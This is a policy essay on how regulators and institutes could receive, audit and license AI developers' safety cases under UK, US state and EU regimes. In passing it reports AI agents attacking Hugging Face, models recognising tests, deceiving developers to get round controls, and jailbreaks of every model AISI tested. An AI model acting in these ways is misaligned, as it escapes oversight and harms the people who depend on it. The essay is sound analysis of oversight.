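Developers have some good reasons to keep a safety case confidential. It may contain trade secrets. Anthropic (2023) told a US government agency that auditors should be able to protect valuable intellectual property, and that a proposed government register of large training runs, including their safety plans, should be confidential. A safety case may also contain details that would help an attacker, such as which harmful tasks a model nearly completed or which requests its filters tend to miss. And engineers may be more candid if only a few officials will read what they write. For example, a company might remove the sentence "We do not know whether this test measures the right ability" from a document that journalists and competitors will see, even though it is useful to a reviewer.

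However, secrecy also keeps weak arguments from people who might notice their flaws. The public cannot tell whether the institute is too lenient, and there are reasons to worry that it might be. Buhl and colleagues point out that reviewing a safety case requires subjective judgement, so a regulator could unduly favour a company. The regulator may also come to rely on the industry for its knowledge of safety. They suggest that the regulator publish guidance on how it reviews safety cases, explain individual decisions, or have its work audited. An institute without legal powers could do the same, and probably has more need to, because it depends on the companies' cooperation.

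AISI has already made this trade-off in its testing. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, by January 2026 AISI had evaluated 22 unnamed models, making 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to perform illicit tasks. It found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and could jailbreak every model. It had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The anonymous results provide some information about the industry, but a hospital or bank cannot use them to decide which model to avoid. AISI has since been more specific in some cases, such as in its published account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

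Confidentiality mostly justifies removing particular passages from a safety case, and much less often withholding the whole argument. A developer could usually publish its risk threshold, main claims, kinds of evidence and largest doubts without helping attackers or rivals very much. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which the UK government published before the Bletchley summit, already encouraged companies to publish their safety policies. The best arrangement is probably for the institute to receive the full safety case and the public a redacted one. The institute could add a statement about whether the missing passages affect the conclusion. The writers would still be somewhat less candid, because they would know that a version of their work would be public.

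### What developers have shared with AISI

Developers have given AISI access to models, but there appears to be no public record, as of late 2026, of a developer giving it a complete safety case for a real system. A company could have done so confidentially, and companies may well send AISI some of the evidence that a safety case would contain when it tests their models.

Even access to models became less certain in 2026. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1, which was released to approved partners on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States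 had access to the model.

The American government then seems to have intervened. Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that, according to Politico's sources, the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements. Asked about future access, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

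GovAI's memorandums would not solve this problem, because a memorandum binds the company at most, and the company's home government may object to sharing even if the company does not. An American official who worried about foreigners testing a model might worry at least as much about a document that explained the model's most dangerous abilities and how its safeguards worked.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill and that its way of working has been under threat. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it praised AISI's work but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

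The government said in January 2025 that it would give AISI a statutory basis. But the plan was meant to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In October 2026, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and would work with them on technical standards.

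AISI may have a good reason to rely on voluntary sharing, since a company is likely to speak more openly to researchers who cannot fine it than to officials who can. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the Commons committee wanted AISI to supply technical evidence and a separate regulator to enforce the rules. This separation would encourage openness only if developers believed that what they told AISI would not reach the regulator, and a regulator would be reluctant to promise that if the information concerned a serious danger.

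### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and examine its safety practices. Someone who only reads a safety case has to trust much of what it contains, but an embedded evaluator can also watch training, talk to staff and look for records that the company left out. For example, the evaluator can ask the red team whether it tried as hard to defeat a safeguard as the developer claims.

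Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations said that earlier, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports and said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

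Later that month, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions about the company's risks and conduct, though it can insist on removing certain narrow kinds of information. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike bank inspectors, who work for an authority that can give the bank orders, the METR employees work for a nonprofit that Anthropic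 chose to let in.

METR's right to dispute redactions addresses part of the confidentiality problem well, because Anthropic can protect a secret but would find it harder to hide that the secret matters. Excluding architecture could still be a problem for some safety cases. For instance, if a developer argues that staff can detect bad behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, a reviewer may need to know whether the architecture lets the model do much of its reasoning in another form.

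SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is doing the closest thing to an outside review of a developer's safety case. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing, so its investigation is narrow and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

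Another objection concerns the choice of evaluator. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Faculty would be a poor choice, however good its staff are. METR and SecureBio are nonprofits, and Anthropic was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

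OpenAI was slower to put its pledge into practice. In October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had also just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had argued for safety cases with Hilton and colleagues. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators learn less from staff who think that talking to them could get them fired. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help.

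Anthropic and OpenAI made these promises voluntarily and could withdraw them, as Anthropic did with its earlier pledge to pause. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation that included auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Under such a law, companies like his might no longer decide whether to admit evaluators.

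## Compulsory reporting without a power to block release

In the first and weakest of the regulatory roles that Buhl and colleagues describe, a regulator would require developers to submit a safety case when they deploy a frontier model, but would gain no formal power to penalise or restrict the deployment. Presumably it could still punish a developer that submitted nothing, since otherwise submission would be voluntary. A developer that submitted an unconvincing safety case would have met its obligations.

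Compulsory reporting would be useful because of what the regulator would learn. Developers know more about frontier models than officials do, and know it earlier. A regulator that read every leading developer's safety cases would find out which safeguards the companies use and how they justify them, and could then write rules for less advanced systems. For example, it might notice that all the convincing arguments about biological weapons rely on a certain kind of monitoring. When a smaller company trains a similarly capable model two years later, the regulator could require that monitoring instead of making the company develop its own argument. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep replacing safety cases with precise rules as the frontier advances.

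They also present the duty as a flexible interim measure. Officials would practise reviewing safety cases while little depended on their verdicts, and would gain enforcement powers only if evidence showed that future models posed serious risks. People who disagree about how dangerous those models will be could accept this, at least for a while.

### The Kolt reporting scheme

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), published six months before the GovAI paper, sets out a more detailed reporting scheme. Markus Anderljung of GovAI contributed to both papers. The scheme could be voluntary or compulsory, and it covers much more than the moment of release.

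Developers would report three kinds of information. The first covers development and deployment, including the design of current and planned training runs, the computing power and data they use, and how people use the finished models. The second covers risks and harms, such as safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents. Incidents would include near misses, which existing databases of AI failures tend to leave out. The third covers technical safeguards and the company's own procedures for mitigating risks, including times when those procedures failed.

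Only governments would receive information about development and deployment, because it is the most useful to competitors. Other developers and independent experts would also see information about risks and mitigations, but developers would have to contribute reports to receive any. In cybersecurity, for example, only the government would learn which data centres a company used for training, but other developers would also learn that its model had discovered a new kind of software flaw. Kolt and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two kinds of information is blurred. A technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard but can also make the model a better product.

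Proposed protections for developers would let a company send its most sensitive findings to some government bodies and not others, so that a biosecurity agency might receive details that a trade department did not. Other developers and outside experts could receive anonymous versions of damaging reports. If reporting were compulsory, the law could include a safe harbour to shield companies from legal liability arising from their participation, and could also punish negligent or deliberate misreporting.

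Kolt and colleagues recognise that a duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from testing rigorously. A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of finding a problem, but a company might still prefer not to know. A developer that only has to report facts has no result to disclose if it never ran the test. GovAI's version has an advantage here because the developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, so a missing test leaves a gap in its argument. The regulator would see the gap, even if it could not make the developer fill it.

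### Learning of a danger without a power to stop it

A developer could submit its safety case on the morning of a launch. If the regulator's staff discovered two weeks later that the main argument relied on a test the model had identified as a test, they could explain the problem to the company, but the company could keep selling the model. Customers may also assume that a regulator that has received a safety case is satisfied with it, in which case the duty to report makes the model look safer than it is.

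Kolt and colleagues say that government bodies receiving the reports need secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to design and carry out policy responses. That authority need not include control over releases. For example, national security officials who read about a new biological capability could propose further evaluations, and a cybersecurity agency could tell power companies which systems to repair first.

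Such responses take time, so the report's timing matters a great deal. In GovAI's version, developers submit the safety case on deployment, which leaves almost no time to prepare. Kolt and colleagues leave the timing open. They consider requiring a report a fixed number of days or weeks before or after deployment, or whenever a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk, though they note that such a level may be harder to define. A report triggered by capability would probably be more useful to a government that cannot delay a release, since a model may become dangerous months before the public can use it.

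GovAI answers the objection by saying that the arrangement is temporary. This is reasonable while officials do not yet know how to judge a safety case, because a regulator could also do harm by blocking releases on the basis of poor reviews. But Buhl and colleagues do not say how much evidence of danger would justify stronger powers. Much of that evidence would come from documents written by the companies that stood to lose from those powers. Unless the original law set a date or a trigger for reconsidering the question, legislators would need to pass a second law, and they might not be willing to until after a disaster.

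### The US executive order

Buhl and colleagues described their proposal as a possible extension of the existing reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. As Kolt and colleagues explain, the order initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of genetic sequences. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training activities, who owned and possessed the model weights (the trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests.

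The order required developers to report only facts. A developer had to report how its model did on the tests, but did not have to argue that the results showed the model was safe enough. The order left the exact content and form of the reports to later policy. It did not let the government block a release because of a bad result.

The federal reporting duty was easy to remove because it rested on a presidential order, which Donald Trump revoked when he returned to office in January 2025. The duty ended without leading to the stronger powers that GovAI had envisaged as a possible next stage. State legislatures did most of the later regulatory work.

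### The state laws

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. A substantially revised version, signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The three laws use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

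The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is an example of this approach. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, and review whether those safeguards are adequate before deploying a model. By the time they deploy a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role outside evaluators played.

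None of this requires the developer to argue that the model is safe enough. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. The New York act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It does not specify what probability of such harm is unacceptable. A developer could lawfully report that its model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that it could not estimate how much its safeguards helped, and that it was releasing the model anyway, provided its framework allowed this.

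However, the developer must also comply with its own framework. If the developer has promised in the framework not to sell a model until a safety case has passed review, as Google DeepMind did for the general release of some models, breaking that promise violates state law. This is probably the most direct support that the state laws give to safety cases. But a company can easily avoid the obligation by leaving the promise out, or by removing it later and publishing the new framework with a justification within 30 days.

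Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. This should discourage a company from claiming far more safety than its evidence supports. But a detailed safety case contains many more claims than a short summary, and a state lawyer could challenge any of them, so a cautious legal department might recommend the summary.

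All three laws also make developers send some information directly to officials. In New York, a large developer must give a new office in the Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. California and Illinois have similar rules. These summaries are confidential, and they can reach the government before the public has access to a model. In this respect they improve on GovAI's proposal, though again the developer only has to summarise its assessment, not defend it.

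Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines: 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But the definition of an incident is narrow. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Under New York's definition, a similar attack would count only if it caused enormous damage, or if the agents deceived their own developer to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Kolt and colleagues' scheme would have covered the attack much more clearly, since it includes cases where a model gains access to an unauthorised network.

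New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois sets the same limits. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. New York can penalize a company for failing to publish a document or report an incident, misleading people, or breaking its own framework, but not simply for releasing a dangerous model.

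One provision of New York's act is closer to registration than licensing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and people officials can contact. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The act has no procedure for rejecting a statement on safety grounds.

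New York has gone some way towards making its law an interim stage. From 2028, the new office must produce an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act. It may also consider additional reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. The act gives examples, such as sending frameworks to the office, but does not limit the office to these. The office could arguably use this power to require safety cases without waiting for the legislature. A developer would probably object that this went further than legislators intended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Even if the office did require safety cases, it could not stop a release because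 of one without new legislation.

### Audits in Illinois

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The California State Assembly lists the removal of this requirement among the changes made to address opposition. Illinois later included audits in its own legislation. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended.

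SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can insist on precautions, such as having the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

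Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a commercial partnership would count. Anthropic, for example, has one with Accenture, which owns Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator. An auditor might also hope that the developer will hire it again the next year, and the act does nothing to prevent this.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's main requirements, including following its own framework. The auditor also describes any important deviations, recommends ways to improve compliance, and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough. For example, a company's framework might require stronger safeguards only when a model can carry out an entire cyberattack alone. The auditor can check that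 the company tested for this ability. If the model can do everything except the final step, and a moderately skilled criminal could complete that step, the company may still pass its audit. In a safety case, the company would also have to justify the threshold.

An audit could make a safety case more believable. Much of the evidence in a safety case concerns what a company did, such as how long it tested a safeguard or whether staff responded to a monitor's warnings. A reviewer who has only the document must take most of this on trust, but an auditor with access to the company's records can check it, at least where the framework covers it.

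The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The Illinois authorities also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may have seen considerably more than the officials who enforce the law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that developers have discretion over what they need to redact, and that the act does not define "internal controls". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original RAISE Act would have given New York's attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol. Under the final version, developers must keep the unredacted information for five years but have no general duty to hand it over.

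### The EU model report

Europe has come closest to requiring a safety case. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks (roughly, the large-scale harms such models could cause), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives providers a voluntary way to meet these duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that providers following the code comply with the act, while other providers must prove compliance another way.

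Unlike the American laws, the code makes providers reach a conclusion. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must determine whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they deploy it. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), they must then submit a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and document the risk assessment and the safeguards. Signatories must update it when the justification weakens.

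This is nearly a safety case, though it has another name. The description of the model and the conditions on the justification correspond to the scope, the test results and safeguards to the evidence, and the justification to the argument. The objective is the weakest part because each provider decides in its own framework what level of risk is acceptable, much as companies do under the Seoul commitments.

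The AI Office does not have to approve the Model Report before the provider releases the model, so the procedure resembles GovAI's reporting role in this respect. But the Commission has enforcement powers that GovAI's regulator would lack. Under the AI Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An unconvincing justification may be evidence that the provider has not assessed or reduced its risks as the act requires. In California, a developer could leave an equally weak argument out of its transparency report.

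## Safety cases as a test of compliance with safety duties

In the second regulatory role that Buhl and colleagues describe, the law would require developers to manage the risks of their frontier systems but let them choose how, and the regulator would use the safety case to judge whether they had done enough. A developer that submits an unconvincing safety case may therefore have broken the law, even though the same submission would satisfy a reporting duty. The EU's AI Act already imposes a general duty of this kind, and Buhl and colleagues thought other jurisdictions might adopt one.

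In other industries, regulators usually check safety cases as part of licensing, but the check can also work without a licence. The regulator could read the safety case after release and then fine the developer, order changes, or use the case to help decide whether the developer had been negligent.

### One duty written in two ways

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains the choice between specific rules and general principles with an example from driving. A government can set a speed limit of 70 miles per hour on motorways, or it can tell people to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know in advance what a limit allows, and a camera can catch them if they break it. Under the general principle, they have to judge the conditions for themselves, and somebody else has to decide case by case whether they judged well.

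Suppose a legislature wants to stop people from using a model to make biological weapons. It could write a rule such as "Before release, the developer must have ten virologists spend 200 hours trying to obtain dangerous help from the model, and the model must refuse 99% of the requests in an official test." An inspector could check compliance using the timesheets and the test score. The legislature could instead write a principle such as "The developer must keep the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon at an acceptable level." The developer could then filter the training data, train the model to refuse, restrict who may use it, or combine these measures. It would explain in its safety case why the measures it chose were enough.

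The two versions can give different results for the same model. If a developer removes nearly all the relevant virology from the training data, the model may answer dangerous requests with nonsense. It would fail the official test because it did not refuse, even though it was harmless. Another model might refuse 99% of the requests in the test but be vulnerable to a jailbreak discovered after officials wrote the test. Under the principle, the first developer could explain why its model was safe, and the second would have to address the jailbreak.

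The principle works only if someone decides what "acceptable" means. Buhl and colleagues say that regulators typically set the objectives when a safety case is part of regulation. In other industries, regulators often define a level of risk that a company must never exceed and a much lower level at which it doesn't have to do anything more. Between the two, the company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every reasonable precaution. If an AI regulator let developers set these levels, the duty might require little more than their existing safety frameworks do.

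### How GovAI compares safety cases with rules

Buhl and colleagues see three advantages in safety cases. The most obvious is flexibility, which matters because regulators may not know which safety practices are adequate, and a rule that is hard to change can lock in a poor one. For example, a law might require developers to train models with human feedback, a common way to make them refuse harmful requests. But in 2024 Schuett and colleagues pointed to research suggesting that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also calls safety cases flexible, though it reports that experts disagree on whether they will make frontier AI much safer.

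Safety cases may also encourage innovation. A developer that has followed every rule has little legal reason to look for a better safeguard, but under a general duty, a better safeguard can strengthen its case. The third advantage is that the work of deciding which practices are adequate falls to developers, who usually have more information, money and expertise than the regulator. Schuett and colleagues warn that moving this responsibility to companies can leave gaps in accountability. After a disaster, the developer and the regulator could each blame the other, since one wrote the safety case and the other accepted it.

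Rules are more transparent and consistent than safety cases. They are usually public and fairly short, so outsiders can see what the regulator demands and whether it enforces this. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Reviewing one also requires judgement, so two reviewers could reach different conclusions about similar models. Schuett and colleagues note that this discretion lets a regulator consider a company's past conduct, but can also lead to arbitrary decisions.

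Rules often cost developers less too, because developers can more easily demonstrate compliance with a rule and know in advance whether a product is legal. Badly written rules are an exception, since they may force companies to pay for precautions that do little good.

On the remaining factors, Buhl and colleagues think either approach could come out ahead:

- **Gaming.** Companies can exploit loopholes in rules. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. But a subjective review may let through a safety case that is not good enough.
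- **Regulatory capture.** Companies may find it easier to lobby over a set of rules than over many separate reviews. On the other hand, reviewers have more room to do a company favours, and a regulator that never has to specify good practice may not develop much expertise of its own.
- **Cost to the regulator.** Rules are expensive to write and keep up to date but cheap to check. Safety cases may cost less to introduce, but each one needs its own review.

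### The conditions that favour safety cases

Buhl and colleagues do not think either approach is better in general. They list six conditions under which a regulator should prefer safety cases, and consider how far frontier AI meets them.

One condition is that rules are hard to specify because experts have little confidence about which precautions reliably work. Buhl and colleagues thought this likely for frontier AI. The systems change quickly, have many uses and lack standard designs, and nobody understands in detail how they work. A related condition is that rules are slow to change. Schuett and colleagues observe that legislation usually takes longest to update, but voluntary standards can also be slow when many parties have to agree on them.

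Another condition is that developers know much more than regulators. Buhl and colleagues thought this likely too, even though several governments had set up safety institutes, because some of what developers know is difficult to convey in a report. The activity should also be risky enough to justify the extra cost of safety cases. They were less sure of this, calling high risk only "possible" because experts disagreed, but thought it difficult to rule out for future systems.

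The last two conditions are that the duty covers few developers and that those developers can afford to comply. With few developers, the total cost is lower and the regulator can review each case more promptly and thoroughly. Buhl and colleagues thought the duty would probably cover few developers, since frontier models required so much computing power, money and specialised expertise that only a handful of companies were making them, but they were not sure this would last. Given the resources needed to build these models, they also expected the companies to be rich enough to bear the cost.

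They concluded that conditions in the industry favoured safety cases for judging when deployment poses an unacceptable risk. However, most of their comparison supports general duties and does not show that the regulator needs a safety case to enforce them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the regulator could ask for various kinds of information without requiring the developer to organise it into an argument. The argument would help the regulator, as it helps people inside a company, by explaining why the evidence is sufficient.

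The use of safety cases in other industries gives less support for using them to test AI developers' compliance than it seems to, because AI safety cases depart so far from established practice. Feakins and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, a major review of the research, defines safety cases by reference to Buhl and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues. A regulator that adopted that definition could receive safety cases quite unlike the ones nuclear inspectors read.

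### When principles should become rules

Schuett and colleagues make a broader argument about how specific the law should be. They see principles and rules as the ends of a spectrum and think a law can place each requirement at a different point on it. For instance, "evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities before release" is more specific than "make the model safe" but leaves the choice of tests open. Three of these researchers also worked on the GovAI paper, so the similar conclusions are not independent support for each other.

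Schuett and colleagues would make a requirement specific only if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. A strong need for legal certainty is another reason for specific rules. If companies have little incentive to act in the public interest, the regulator should either write specific rules or closely monitor how companies apply the principles. Whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should fill in the details depends on who has the expertise, who can update the requirement quickly, and whose interests are closest to the public's.

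They apply these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. They conclude that the law could already be quite specific about what developers must report, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. The law could also be fairly specific about how outsiders report ordinary software flaws, since many companies already run programmes for this. Cybersecurity falls in between, because national security experts know a lot about protecting secrets but less about attacks unique to AI.

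Requirements for capability evaluations, safety frameworks and misuse prevention should stay general for longer. In 2024, dangerous capability tests had no established best practices, and a developer's own staff were often best at eliciting its model's capabilities. For misuse prevention, Schuett and colleagues suggest that a standards body could specify a result, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, without specifying how to achieve it.

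"From Principles to Rules" proposes that regulators closely oversee companies, rather than issue vague principles and then leave them alone. Regulators would need investigative powers, the discretion to correct bad practices and perhaps permanent staff in developers' offices. Developers might have to submit safety cases before deployment. More of the requirements would become rules as best practices emerged and regulators gained experience.

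American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction, from specific rules towards principles. The early rules were burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, and the regulator began to move towards principles in the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues point out that, unlike in AI, regulators initially knew more than the industry did, because the US military had developed nuclear technology first. An AI regulator that started with detailed rules would write them with much less knowledge.

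The proposal depends on regulators finding it easier to judge a company's safety practices than to specify good ones. This is plausible up to a point, since an official may notice that a developer tested its model only in English without knowing how to design a complete test. But an official who finds no flaw in a safety case has not shown that it has none. General duties therefore suit a regulator that knows too little to write good rules but enough to recognise a bad argument. If the regulator knows far less than the developer, it can do neither well, and the developer effectively judges its own compliance.

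Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong. Such rules could ban models with certain capabilities or limit the computing power developers may use for training. A limit on computing power is crude, but a regulator can enforce it without judging an argument about how a model will behave.

### Rules behind the frontier

Buhl and colleagues also propose combining rules with safety cases. A regulator could write rules for well-understood risks, or require particular safeguards, and use safety cases for the rest. The rules could cover more as the frontier advanced, as they could under a reporting duty.

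Suppose the first three models able to help substantially with cyberattacks all need safety cases in the same year. The regulator finds that every persuasive safety case relies on checking the identity of users who want the most dangerous functions and keeping logs for six months. It then makes both measures compulsory for any later model with similar abilities. Developers of those later models follow the rule instead of writing safety cases, while the leading companies write safety cases for whatever their newest models can do. Reviewers can concentrate on a few unfamiliar systems, and smaller companies avoid much of the expense of safety cases.

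However, a safeguard that works for one model may not work for another with the same abilities. If a developer publishes a model's weights, identity checks are of little use because people can run the model on their own computers. The rule would have to specify the form of release as well as the capability, and perhaps require a safety case for any model that did not fit. Officials would also have to write the rule before many other companies caught up.

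The leading companies would have considerable influence over the rules, since officials would derive the rules from those companies' safety cases. An expensive safeguard that suits a large company could become compulsory for all its smaller competitors. The regulator would have to check whether the safeguard was necessary or merely common.

### Whether the conditions still hold in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's warning about its Astra models have strengthened the case for treating frontier AI as high risk since 2024. Rules are still difficult to specify. OpenAI published its guidelines for safer reinforcement learning only in September 2026, after the attack. A regulator writing detailed rules two years earlier could easily have focused on release and missed the danger during training.

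Whether there are still only a few developers depends partly on how the law defines them. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, but not all of them make models as capable as the best. If a duty covers only models that match the best, the number of developers should stay fairly small. A fixed threshold of computing power will probably cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of New York's. New York also has a revenue threshold, which helps ensure that the companies with the heaviest duties can afford to comply. But a smaller company with a dangerous model would escape those duties, so a regulator would need something like the hybrid to cover it.

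The government's expertise has improved, at least in Britain, where AISI's testing record shows that its staff can find weaknesses in developers' safeguards. But AISI cannot count on early access to new American models, so its staff may have the skill to judge a safety case but lack the information they need.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, recommends general duties for frontier developers and a regulator with the expertise and powers to enforce them. It reports that some people want AISI to become that regulator, while others fear that this would damage its cooperation with companies. The paper leans towards keeping AISI separate, to advise an independent regulator. It suggests that the Trump administration might regard foreign regulation of American models as overreach, which would make the separation more valuable. The regulator would then depend on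 AISI to judge whether a safety case was sound, but would still need enough expertise to decide what to do when AISI and the developer disagreed.

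## Regulatory approval before deployment

Under licensing, a developer cannot release a frontier model until the regulator has accepted its safety case. If the regulator has doubts, it can withhold the licence. A regulator that only checks compliance may discover a flaw in the safety case after millions of people have started using the model.

### From application to revocation

Clymer and colleagues would have the regulator assess the whole "macrosystem" that a developer applies to deploy. The macrosystem consists of every running copy of the model, the software around the copies, and people such as those who read flagged conversations. The application also covers who may use the system and for how long. Clymer and colleagues count use by the developer's own staff as deployment, so a licence could cover that too.

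In the safety case, the developer lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as a criminal using the model to shut down a hospital's network. It defends its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers allowed to retrain the model will keep to their contracts. It splits the macrosystem into smaller parts and argues, by inability, control, trustworthiness or deference, that none of them could cause these outcomes alone. It then has to argue that they could not do so together, an easily neglected step. For example, if one agent can read customers' files but not send email, and another can send email but not read files, each could pass a test that they would fail together.

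The regulator's staff check the argument, rerun some of the tests and ask for whatever is missing. Buhl and colleagues say that a review body should ideally have access to the model and powers to gather information, as well as expertise and time. It can then refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggest a scale for matching deployment to risk, which a licensing regulator could adopt:

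| What the assessment finds | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Severe risk is very unlikely, even after later enhancements | Deploy without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but the results are inconclusive | Deploy, keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Some uses are dangerous and others are safe | Deploy with safeguards, such as identity checks, limits on retraining and bans on certain uses |
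| Severe risk that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence | Do not deploy, protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

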